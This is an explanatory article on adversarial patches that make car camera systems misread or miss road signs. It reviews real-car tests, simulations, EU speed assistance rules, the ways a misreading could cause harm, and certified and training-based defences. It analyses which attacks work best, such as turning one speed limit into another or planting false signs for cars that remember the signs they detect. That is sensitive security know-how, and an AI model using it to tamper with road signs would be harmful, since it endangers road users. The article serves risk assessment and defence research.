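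The best-known demonstration came from the security company McAfee, whose *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both used a Mobileye camera system with the EyeQ3 chip. McAfee's researchers first made stickers that fooled their own classifier through a webcam, then tested stickers against the cars' cameras. The Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The error persisted as they removed stickers one by one, even when only a short strip of black tape remained, slightly changing the look of a digit.

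McAfee calls this a targeted error, but the laboratory examples it shows turned 35 into 45, so it is unclear whether anyone chose 85 in advance. The tape also worked without an optimised pattern or a search, seemingly by exploiting an ordinary weakness in reading digits. Similarly, GRAPHITE needed only a tiny change to turn one German speed limit into another. Pairs of speed limits that look alike may be the easiest targets on real cars too.

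The cruise control also used the false limit. When the researcher driving the car double-tapped a lever to engage it, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researcher braked long before it reached that speed. McAfee nonetheless describes the work as "highly academic", and told Fortune (2020) that the issue was not a serious risk to motorists. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera did not make the same mistake, though McAfee tested it only briefly. Mobileye said its newer versions dealt with the problem. At the time, the latest Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras and did not appear to read speed limit signs at all.

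### Thirty combinations on four cars

Morgulis and colleagues tested one car, and McAfee's main result concerns one generation of one camera. These results prove that a sign made without access to a production system can fool it, but they don't show how common the weakness is. To measure that, Wang and colleagues tested four current models under the same conditions. The sign recognition systems in those models made up at least a third of all such systems sold in the United States in 2023. To avoid exposing any one manufacturer, they listed five models, one of which they had not tested.

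The team chose three published hiding attacks, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' RP2. For each attack, they computed patterns on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates for the cars' own systems. They aimed to make the cars miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Because not every car could read both signs, there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, and the team tested each one in three drives.

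The attack failed on all three runs in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on all three in the other two, which both involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for patterns transferred between academic models in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Each combination of pattern and car either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. If chance had decided each run, some combinations should have worked once or twice, so whether a pattern works seems to depend mostly on the match between pattern and car. An attacker with the right pattern for the vulnerable car could expect it to keep working, while repeating a bad one would not help. All the successes came from one of the four cars, so the overall rate of 6.67% is not the chance that a given patch will fool a passing car.

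Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. A pattern that worked on half of all approaches would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three runs. Chance alone cannot explain why 28 combinations never succeeded, but one or two of them might have succeeded in a longer test.

Wang and colleagues also tested the cars only at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so the study does not cover ordinary road speeds, rain or night. A slow approach gives a car more frames in which to recognise a sign, which probably makes the sign harder to hide. The attacks relied entirely on transfer, and someone able to query a car's network directly, such as its supplier, might find patterns that work much more often. The study is strong evidence that published hiding attacks rarely transfer to these cars. It is only indirect evidence about misread signs, because it did not test attacks that make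 a system read one real sign as another.

### Signs that a car remembers

In these tests, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars used a feature that earlier research had overlooked, which they call spatial memorization. Once such a car has detected a stop sign, it keeps the result in memory even if a later frame doesn't show the sign. It drops the result only when it is no longer needed, for example when the car passes the sign's position.

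This changes what each attack has to achieve. Suppose that the system checks for a sign at n moments during the approach, and that the attack succeeds at moment i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other moments. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because one correct detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack needs only one success, since the car will then remember a sign that does not exist:

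P(hiding succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a pattern has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, the hiding attack, which must work every time, succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The appearing attack needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger pattern.

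| Success at each of five moments | Hiding attack on the car | Appearing attack on the car |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

A pattern has to work about 87% of the time at each moment to have an even chance of hiding a sign from this car. An appearing attack needs only about 13%. If a paper reports a 50% success rate for both kinds of attack, they look equally dangerous, but this car would almost always detect the sign a hiding attack targets and almost always accept the fake sign from an appearing attack.

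The gap is this large because the calculation treats the five moments as independent. Successive frames show the same printed pattern from nearly the same angle in the same light, so a pattern that fails in one frame will often fail in the next. If all five moments always went the same way, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time and memory would make no difference. Real approaches must lie between these two cases. If both attacks have the same chance at each moment, hiding can never be easier than appearing under this rule, but the size of the gap depends on how similar the moments are.

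The results on the cars fit poor transfer from the surrogates to the cars' own networks, with memory as an additional obstacle, better than they fit memory alone. Memory alone could roughly account for the low success rate. If a hiding attack had to succeed at five independent moments, each at the original papers' average rate of 51.6%, it would succeed 3.7% of the time, which is not far from the measured 6.67%. But the few successes should then have been scattered among the combinations, whereas two combinations succeeded three times out of three, which would be very unlikely by chance.

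The two detector goals, hiding and appearing, correspond only roughly to the untargeted and targeted goals of an attack on a classifier. Hiding resembles the untargeted goal because the attacker only has to suppress the right answer. Appearing resembles the targeted goal because the attacker has to make the system report one particular sign. Suppressing the right answer is usually easier than forcing a particular one when attacking a classifier, but it can be much harder when the car remembers signs it has already detected.

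When a car misreads a sign, it can both record a false sign and miss the real one. Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen speed limit 40% of the time, another wrong label 30% of the time, and "stop" the remaining 30%. On single images, the patch has an untargeted success rate of 70% and a targeted rate of 40%. If the car checks the sign five times, independently, and remembers every reading, the probability that it records the chosen speed limit at least once is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The probability that it never records "stop" is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

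The order has reversed because the definition of success has changed. Some wrong label would still register at least once 99.8% of the time, more often than the chosen one, but it is difficult to keep the correct label from registering at any point in the approach. In this example, the car would usually end up with both a stop sign and a speed limit in memory, and the danger would depend on its software's rules for handling the contradiction. Manufacturers do not publish those rules, so a success rate on single pictures cannot be converted into one on the road, even for a classifier identical to the car's.

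### A later test of appearing attacks

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (November 2025), which shares two authors with the study by Wang and colleagues, presents an appearing attack named DiffSign. Memory makes this kind of attack easier. DiffSign uses an image generator to produce pictures that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but that most people would take for artwork or advertising. The team computed the pictures using the YOLO v5 detector and tested them on production cars from two leading brands.

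The team tried to make one car report a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. They put the picture either straight ahead or to the side and drove past it ten times in each arrangement. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, with an observer in the back watching the displays. After each run, the team moved the car away and checked that its memory was clear. The cars showed the false sign in 97% of the runs.

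The difference in goals explains only part of the gap from 6.67%, because DiffSign also transfers better than older methods. The study compared it in simulation with a version of an older attack, SIB, that makes stop signs appear. Wang and colleagues had used the hiding version of SIB on their cars. SIB fooled the detector it was made on 98.6% of the time, but seven others only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time. DiffSign succeeded in 42% to 100% of attempts against detectors it was not made on. Many of the failures on production cars may therefore have occurred because the patterns fit one surrogate too closely. If so, a better method could also make hiding attacks succeed more often.

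The cars' memory of signs they had detected probably helped the attacks too. On the research detector, DiffSign's false stop sign registered in only 47.8% of frames at night, but according to the study, a car with spatial memorization would still have been fooled every time. This is a calculation, because the car tests took place by day and did not include stop signs. In the same study, 121 people looked at various pictures and said whether they saw a real sign. For the DiffSign pictures, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Some of the pictures evidently look enough like a sign to mislead people as well, which may be one reason they transfer.

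Two cars and two false signs are a small sample, and DiffSign does not alter a real sign. Morgulis and colleagues and McAfee still seem to provide the main evidence on whether patches can make a production car read one sign as another, but the systems they tested are now at least six years old. Neither study shows whether a targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one on a current car.

Any new test will also have to allow for mistakes that cars make without any attack. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) describes a study by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, in which one production car, the MG ZS, displayed the wrong speed limit one time in four. A patch with no effect could appear to succeed as an untargeted attack 25% of the time on such a car, unless the researchers also drove past the same sign without the patch.

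## What can happen on the road when a sign is misread?

A wrong label affects traffic only when a person or a system acts on it, so the danger depends on how the car uses the label. Some cars only show it to the driver as an icon on the dashboard. In others, an assistance system uses it to warn the driver or change the speed. A driverless car chooses its own speed, but it may also have a map and other sensors that contradict the label.

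### A wrong icon on the dashboard

When a car displays the signs it reads but doesn't act on them, an error can do harm only by misleading the driver. A driver approaching a patched stop sign can still see that it is a stop sign, and an icon showing a limit of 120 km/h at a junction would look absurd. A plausible error, such as showing a limit of 50 km/h instead of 30, is easier to believe, especially once the sign is out of sight and only the icon remains.

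The icon may also change too late to matter on the approach, because an attentive driver has already read the sign by then. It changed this late in the cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Speed assistance in the European Union

The European Union requires new cars to do more than display the speed limit. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares the car's speed with the limit and reacts if the car is too fast. According to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, the requirement covers new models from July 2022 and all new cars sold from July 2024. Manufacturers can choose between a warning sound, a vibrating pedal, a pedal that pushes back against the foot, and automatic speed control, all of which the driver can override.

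The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. At normal speeds, the system must determine the new limit within two seconds of the car passing the sign. In a car that uses sound, a visual warning starts within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding that limit. If the driver keeps speeding, the sound follows after three seconds at 30% or more above the limit, or after six seconds at a slight excess. It may last at most five seconds. A car with speed control must start to slow within 1.5 seconds by reducing engine power, and passenger cars and vans may also brake. The deceleration may not exceed 3 m/s², and the driver can cancel it by pressing the accelerator harder.

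Under these rules, a limit read too low and a limit read too high have very different effects. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h, the speed limit, and misreads a sign as 30. If the car has a warning sound, the driver hears it for a few seconds. If the car has speed control, it slows down, but at 3 m/s² it needs at least 4.6 seconds and 71 metres to reach 30 km/h, and the driver can intervene at any point. The misreading is a nuisance, and a possible hazard for someone following too closely.

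Suppose a car in a 30 zone misreads the sign as 80. Its intelligent speed assistance (ISA) gives no warning until the driver exceeds 80. It doesn't make the car speed up, so an attentive driver loses a safeguard but is no worse off than in an older car without ISA.

With cruise control on, the same error can make the car accelerate, as it did in McAfee's Tesla test. The EU rules require a car under cruise control to slow to the limit it has read or else warn the driver. A cruise control that also speeds up to match a newly read sign goes beyond that requirement, and it can accelerate the car past the real limit if it misreads the sign as a higher one.

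Many ISA systems can check the camera's reading against a map, but under the regulation's preamble, posted signs with a number "should always take precedence over any other in-vehicle available information". This makes sense at roadworks, where a map may not include a temporary limit. It also helps an attacker, because if the camera reads a patched 30 sign as 80, a system that applies the principle literally will discard the correct limit in its map.

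Manufacturers can decide how literally to apply it. The same preamble describes the combination of a camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art, and the rules are meant to allow different technical solutions. A manufacturer could, for instance, program its cars to treat a reading of 80 on a residential street as unreliable. Outsiders cannot easily tell which cars do this.

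Official approval of an intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system is not evidence that it resists patches. In the road test, the system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% on each of three types of road. It can therefore pass even if it shows a wrong limit for up to a tenth of the distance without any attack. The requirement also excludes signs that are partly covered or significantly damaged, including by vandalism. The European Commission lists manipulated signs among the causes of ambiguous information. It responded by defining ISA as a "best-effort" aid and leaving responsibility with the driver.

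The regulation covers only speed limits, so it does not protect a driver against a missed stop sign. If the camera misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the system could even register a new limit.

### Driverless cars and their maps

Without a driver to notice the error, a car needs another source of information. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2020) says it prepares for a new area by sending cars with human drivers down every street and using their recordings to build a detailed map, which includes speed limits, stop signs and crosswalks. A driverless car on the same street then compares its sensor data with the map. If the road has changed, the car can adjust its route and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. The maps can even include "implied" stops in parking lots, where there is no sign, according to Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal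 with the chaos*.

A patch on a mapped stop sign is therefore much less likely to keep the car from stopping. Even if the classifier outputs a speed limit, the map still shows a stop sign, and the mismatch could reveal that something is wrong. In its account, Waymo doesn't explain which source the car follows when the two disagree, so this protection is plausible but not proven.

Like the spatial memorization in some production cars, a map protects less against false signs than against attacks that hide real ones. Waymo states that its cars also respond to temporary stop signs, which no map can list in advance. If the camera detects a stop sign that is missing from the map, the car cannot ignore it, because a road crew might have put it there.

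Recent faults in Waymo's cars show what can happen when an instruction is not on the map, although no attack caused them. American school buses fold out a stop sign and flash red lights when children get on or off. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because its robotaxis had failed to stop for such buses. In November 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the software update had solved the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after the date Waymo said the update was fully in place.

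In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Here, as with the school buses, the fault may lie in how the cars planned their route rather than in what they recognised. Either way, temporary instructions seem to be a weak point even when nobody has tampered with them. A missed stop leads to a crash only if someone is in the way, and Waymo's recall filing on the school buses reported no collisions.

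### Which errors do the most harm?

The table lists the errors roughly from most to least dangerous, based on a judgement about what a car would do rather than on crash data.

| Error | If the car acts on it | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop or yield sign | It enters the junction without giving way | Crossing traffic and pedestrians |
| Limit read too high | It drives too fast, or fails to warn a driver who does | Pedestrians, cyclists and the car's occupants |
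| False stop | It brakes where nobody expects it to | Drivers close behind |
| Limit read too low | It slows down, or warns without cause | Drivers close behind |

A missed stop comes first because other people also rely on the sign. A driver on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait, and may have no time to react if it doesn't.

How dangerous a limit read too high is depends on the size of the error. The distance a car needs to stop is

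d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The table assumes one second of reaction and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
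| 20 km/h | 6 m | 2 m | 8 m |
| 30 km/h | 8 m | 5 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 14 m | 28 m |
| 80 km/h | 22 m | 35 m | 57 m |

Suppose a child runs into the road 13 metres ahead of a car in a 30 km/h zone. At 30 km/h, the car stops just in time. If it has misread the sign as 80 and is driving at that speed, it reaches the child before the brakes take effect and hits at 80 km/h, with about seven times the energy it would have at 30. At 50 km/h, the car covers 14 metres during the reaction time alone, so it also hits the child without slowing down. Misreading 30 as 50 is therefore dangerous too, and it is the kind of error a driver is least likely to question.

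An automated system may react faster than a person, which shortens the reaction distance but not the braking distance. Even with no reaction time, a car travelling at 80 km/h would need 35 metres to stop. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced that all new passenger cars and vans in the EU must have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists from July 2026. A patch on a sign does not disable this braking, because the system responds to the person, not the sign. Emergency braking can reduce the harm from a missed stop sign or a false speed limit, but it cannot make up for driving far too fast.

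A false stop is dangerous mostly because the car behind may hit the one that brakes. If both cars brake equally hard, the second avoids a collision only if the gap is at least the distance it covers while its driver reacts, which is 14 metres at 50 km/h and 22 metres at 80 km/h. A false stop on a fast road could therefore be worse than a limit read slightly too high in town, which would change the order in the first table. A limit read too low is usually the mildest error, at least where the rules cap deceleration at 3 m/s².

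### Is a chosen error more dangerous?

Woitschek and Schneider, who work for the car parts supplier ZF, studied only targeted attacks because they believe these can do the most damage in practice. They argue that an attacker who controls the exact output avoids minor confusions, such as a 30 limit being read as 20. They did not test whether targeted attacks do the most damage.

For speed limits, the danger depends on which wrong label the classifier gives. A car that reads 30 as 20 drives more slowly than it needs to, while a car that reads 30 as 80 may need more than four times the distance to stop than it would at 30. An untargeted attack ends at whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, which may well be the harmless one.

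The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks matters much less for stop signs, because almost any wrong label removes the instruction to stop. Of the 42 wrong labels in the German collection, "yield" still requires the car to give way and "no entry" might stop it too, but nearly all the others would let it drive on. A driver on the main road is in about the same danger whether the other car mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit or a roundabout sign. Making the classifier see a particular speed limit adds to the harm only if the car also accelerates.

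The two goals can be compared by multiplying the chance of success by the harm. Let p_any be the chance that an untargeted attack causes some error, p_chosen the chance that a targeted attack produces its label, h_chosen the harm done by that label, and h_avg the average harm of the errors that the untargeted attack causes. The targeted attack is the more dangerous one if

h_chosen / h_avg > p_any / p_chosen

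In Wei and colleagues' experiment on Chinese street scenes, the untargeted attack succeeded 1.5 times as often as the targeted one. At that ratio, a targeted attack would be worthwhile only if the chosen label did at least 1.5 times as much harm as an average error. An attack on a 30 sign easily meets that condition if the alternative is a reading of 20, but an attack on a stop sign usually does not. The ratio is only an illustration, because it comes from one small experiment. It also leaves out the other errors a targeted patch may cause when it fails to produce the chosen label, and these make a targeted attack more worthwhile.

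Forcing a specific wrong label tends to take the least effort in the cases where the choice of label matters most. GRAPHITE had to change far fewer pixels to turn one speed limit into another than to turn a stop sign into a speed limit. An attacker can therefore get a dangerous speed limit with a small change, and can avoid the extra effort of targeting a stop sign because any wrong label could make a car run it.

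An attacker who controls the label has another advantage that Woitschek and Schneider do not mention. The attacker might pick an error that a driver will believe, or that will pass the car's check against its map. A limit of 50 on a 30 street could pass both checks, while an arbitrary wrong label might fail them. If cars check signs more thoroughly in future, targeted attacks may become more dangerous relative to untargeted ones, though they will also be harder to carry out.

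### What simulated cars do

Testing a missed stop sign on a real road could kill someone, so researchers have turned to simulation. Three recent studies used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test how a complete simulated car reacts to its camera images, but only one of them altered stop signs.

In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues edited a simulator's stop sign to carry five patterns modelled on earlier attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. A detector gave the clean sign a score of 75%, and every pattern lowered that score. For the driving test, they used the type of pattern that had lowered it most. The car approached at 85 km/h and braked steadily as soon as the detector's score for the stop sign passed a set threshold.

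The car stopped about 4 metres before the clean sign but about 10 metres beyond the altered one. The detector still recognised the altered sign, but later, when it was closer and larger in the picture. At 85 km/h, the difference of almost 15 metres corresponds to a delay of about 0.6 seconds. If the car braked at 7 m/s², as in the example above, it started braking about 44 metres before the clean sign but only 30 metres before the altered one, which it passed at about 43 km/h.

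A patch can be dangerous even if it only briefly delays detection of the sign. The danger depends heavily on speed. At 50 km/h a car needs only 14 metres to stop once it is braking, so if it detected the altered sign from the same 30 metres, it would stop in time. The test speed of 85 km/h is high for the approach to a junction, and the car used no map. Romano Martinez and colleagues also give only one stopping position for each condition in the main comparison, so the result shows how the failure can happen but not how often. Two changes to the simulated car, one to its braking and one that added a side camera, made it stop before the altered sign again.

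Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for complete programs that steer and brake a simulated car. They put their patches on the road surface instead of on signs, and they had full access to the weights of each agent's neural network. In one attack they tried to make the car stop for no reason, and in another they tried to make it leave its lane.

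The false stops worked on all three agents. In the most detailed test, the car stopped in all three runs with the patch, but drove on when the patch contained only random noise. The steering attacks at first failed completely. In two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, the network predicts a series of points for the car to drive through, and a separate controller turns them into steering commands. If those points lead too far from the planned route, a rule based on satellite positioning replaces them with the direction of the next point on the route. The patches shifted the predicted points to the left, but the car stayed in its lane.

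When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the steering attack succeeded. NEAT kept to its lane even without its rules, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues also calculated that TCP's rules alone make a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. No sign was involved, so the comparison with misread signs is loose. But the agents could check the steering against their route, and they had no similar way to check whether a stop was justified. A map of stop signs could provide one, except for temporary signs.

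Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, also tried to cause false stops, but with patches on pedestrians' clothing. They hid a stop-sign pattern inside a picture of a red flower, computed the patch using a public detector and tested it on a different model. They examined the driving agent's description of the scene separately from the car's behavior.

With a single pedestrian in plain clothes standing near a junction, the agent reported a stop sign about 10 times per run on average. This rose to about 18 when the pedestrian's shirt showed the patched flower, and to 19 with the ordinary flower. By the model's output alone, the attack had worked, but it never made the car come to a full stop. The table shows the number of full stops in ten runs of each kind. In runs with two pedestrians, each wore half of the picture.

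| Clothing | One, standing | One, walking | Two, standing | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Red flower with patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The car stopped only when two pedestrians walked beside it and stayed in its view. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that an error has to persist before it changes how the car drives. The evidence that the patch mattered is weaker. If the patch had no effect, chance would still produce a lead as large as five stops to one over plain clothes about 7% of the time, and could easily produce the difference between five stops and three.

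Size also mattered. When the researchers put the same patched flower on a stop-sign post in place of the sign, the car stopped much as it would for a real sign. A patch on a sign is large, faces the road and stays where signs normally are, so the failures with clothing do not mean it would fail too.

The choice of driving agent is another limitation. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues checked 27 agents and found only one that reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on where there was none. They suspect that the others never learned to, because the competition penalises running a stop sign less than many other offences. Hiding a stop sign would make little difference to an agent that ignores stop signs, so tests with such agents are a poor measure of the danger on a real road.

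### Has anyone done this on a public road?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone using an adversarial patch on a road sign to cause harm. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a patch can pass for graffiti and a crash investigator might have no reason to suspect the sign.

People do interfere with driverless cars, but by simpler means than adversarial patches. In Denver in 2026, a man repeatedly stopped his car in front of Waymo's robotaxis, trapped them with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. The cars treat cones as marking an area they must not enter, Tangermann explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026). He did this more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office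 did not press charges because it saw no damage.

The cones had the same effect as a false stop sign but required no surrogate model, queries or printer. Someone who wanted to make a junction dangerous could likewise remove or cover the stop sign, which would also mislead human drivers. A patch offers an advantage mainly to an attacker who wants automated cars to fail without people noticing. That attacker would have to rely on a patch made for other models, and such patches rarely worked on the production cars Wang and colleagues tested.

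## What protects sign recognition against patches?

Carmakers cannot stop people from putting stickers on road signs, so protection has to come from the software that reads the signs or from the systems around it. Most defences only make particular attacks less likely to succeed, but certified defences prove, for a given picture, that no patch up to a stated size can change the label. The best-known certified defence works by covering parts of the picture.

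### Covering a patch without knowing where it is

If the software could cover the patch with a blank square, the classifier would have only the untouched part of the sign to go on and would usually label it correctly. But the software does not know where the patch is. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solved this by trying a blank square, or mask, in many positions. The masks overlap so much that any patch up to a chosen size lies completely inside at least one of them. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed every s pixels, each mask has to be at least

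p + s − 1

pixels wide. Using fewer masks saves time, but they have to be further apart and therefore larger, so each one hides more of the sign.

In the first round, the classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the software outputs that label. Otherwise, it tests each minority label by keeping the mask that produced it and adding every mask in the set in turn as a second one. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, the software outputs it. If no minority label passes, it outputs the majority label.

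Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit", and only one of 36 masks covers the whole patch. In the first round, the classifier might label 35 of the masked pictures "speed limit" and one "stop". The software then adds each second mask to the picture labeled "stop". The first mask already covers the patch, so all 36 new pictures show only parts of the real sign, and the classifier labels them all "stop". The software therefore outputs "stop", despite the first-round majority.

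The proof assumes only that the classifier labels the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. Once a mask covers the patch, the picture is identical to a masked picture of the clean sign, so its label is correct. A wrong label cannot be unanimous in the first round, because the mask that covers the patch produces the correct one. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. The software also cannot default to a wrong majority label, because the correct label would then be in the minority and would already have passed the second round.

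The guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch, however the attacker found it, and for both targeted and untargeted attacks, even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights and the defence. To find how often it applies, researchers take clean test pictures with known labels and check every pair of masks on each one. The share of pictures that pass, called the certified accuracy, is a minimum for the accuracy under any patch of the assumed size. The check needs the sign's true label, which a car does not have, so there is no way to check on the road whether the guarantee covers the sign ahead.

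The best version certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. It labelled 83.9% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same type of network without the defence.

### Signs with the digits covered

A dog is usually still recognisable when a square of the photograph is masked, but one mask can hide the central digits that are all that distinguish one speed limit sign from another. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, using the German signs of GTSRB, 36 masks and a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With a small, ordinarily trained network, a mask near the edge caused errors on about 3% of the signs, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. To pass certification, a picture must be classified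 correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks, so the four central masks alone ruled out nearly every sign. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test passed.

Saxena and colleagues kept the defence unchanged but trained the network differently. They covered every training picture with a random pair of the same masks, choosing central positions more often, so the network had to learn to recognise signs from the parts still visible. The table shows the results on 2,000 test pictures, in per cent.

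| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With ordinary training, the defence made the networks slightly less accurate on patched signs, because they misread so many masked pictures. With mask-aware training, the defence helped both networks, and the certified share rose by more than 50 percentage points. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

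The patches in the last two columns were digital, and Saxena and colleagues computed them against the undefended network. An attacker who took the masks into account might reduce accuracy further. For the mask-aware ResNet-50, accuracy under the worst possible patches must lie between the certified 60.0% and the measured 85.7%.

The defence lowers accuracy on clean signs by more than the 0.6 and 2.4 points that Saxena and colleagues report, because they compare two networks that both use it. A carmaker would compare the protected network with one that has no defence. In that comparison, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.7%, so it misreads 6.3% of clean signs instead of 0.8%. Almost every sign on the road is clean, so a car with this defence would probably make far more mistakes in total than one without it.

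Training also can't help when a mask hides everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, because no network can then tell them apart. Saxena and colleagues do not say how many speed limit signs their networks certified after the new training. That figure would be important because speed limit signs are the easiest for an attacker to turn into one another.

The defence also takes time because it runs the classifier at least 36 times per picture, and up to 666 times when the labels disagree. Xiang and colleagues' most accurate version took 0.67 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Small sign crops need less computing than photographs. Xiang and colleagues also suggest checking only some frames or running the masked pictures in parallel.

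### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee applies only to patches that fit inside one mask, so the designer has to guess how large an attacker's patch could be. A higher guess requires larger masks, which lower the certified share. On ImageNet, the certified share fell to 46.1% for a patch covering about 8% of the picture and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter.

A single mask may not cover two patches in different places, even if both are tiny. Xiang and colleagues extended the defence to this case by using pairs of masks, which requires checking the classifier under up to four masks at once. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, they certified 45.8% of the pictures against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. The certified share also fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of up to 1%, however long and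 thin.

Many attacks on signs fall outside these limits. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers on one sign, and GRAPHITE altered 16.6% of the picture on average. The certificate from the GTSRB study applies only to a single square covering 2.4% of the picture, so it guarantees nothing against either attack, although the masks might still help in practice. The certificate also doesn't cover the detector, and a patch might keep the detector from finding the sign at all.

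### Teaching a network what a sign looks like

Masking makes the classifier slower and less accurate. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to avoid both problems by changing only how the classifier is trained. In their method, LAMDA, a model that handles both pictures and text first describes each type of sign in a sentence, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A second model turns each description and each sign's name into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

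The classifier then trains on clean pictures with a loss that has three parts:

L = L_label + λ · L_description + μ · L_name

The first part is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The second pulls the network's internal representation of a picture towards the description of the correct sign and away from the descriptions of other signs. The third accounts for how similar the signs' names are, so that "speed limit 50" counts as closer to "speed limit 60" than to "no entry". The weights λ and μ set the influence of the second and third parts. The descriptions are no longer needed after training, and the classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

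MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four networks against artificial shadows, light patterns and the RP2 patches of Eykholt and colleagues. The largest gains were 12.5 percentage points under shadows and 13.2 under light, but they were smaller against patches. The table shows the share of patched signs that each network labelled correctly.

| Network | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, LAMDA | LISA, ordinary | LISA, LAMDA |
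|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.4% | 54.8% | 51.5% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 55.3% | 60.4% | 56.8% | 64.6% |
| Swin-T | 66.9% | 69.1% | 53.0% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.9% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 46.5% |

LAMDA helped in all eight cases, but the networks still misread between 31% and 54% of the patched signs. Some of the gain may have come from making up for weak ordinary training rather than from resisting patches. On GTSRB, the two ResNets started at only 96% accuracy on clean signs, which is low for this dataset, and they improved by about four points, almost as much as they gained on patched signs. Still, the content of the descriptions seems to matter. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced them with unrelated text, ResNet-18 did worse on shadowed signs than it had with ordinary training.

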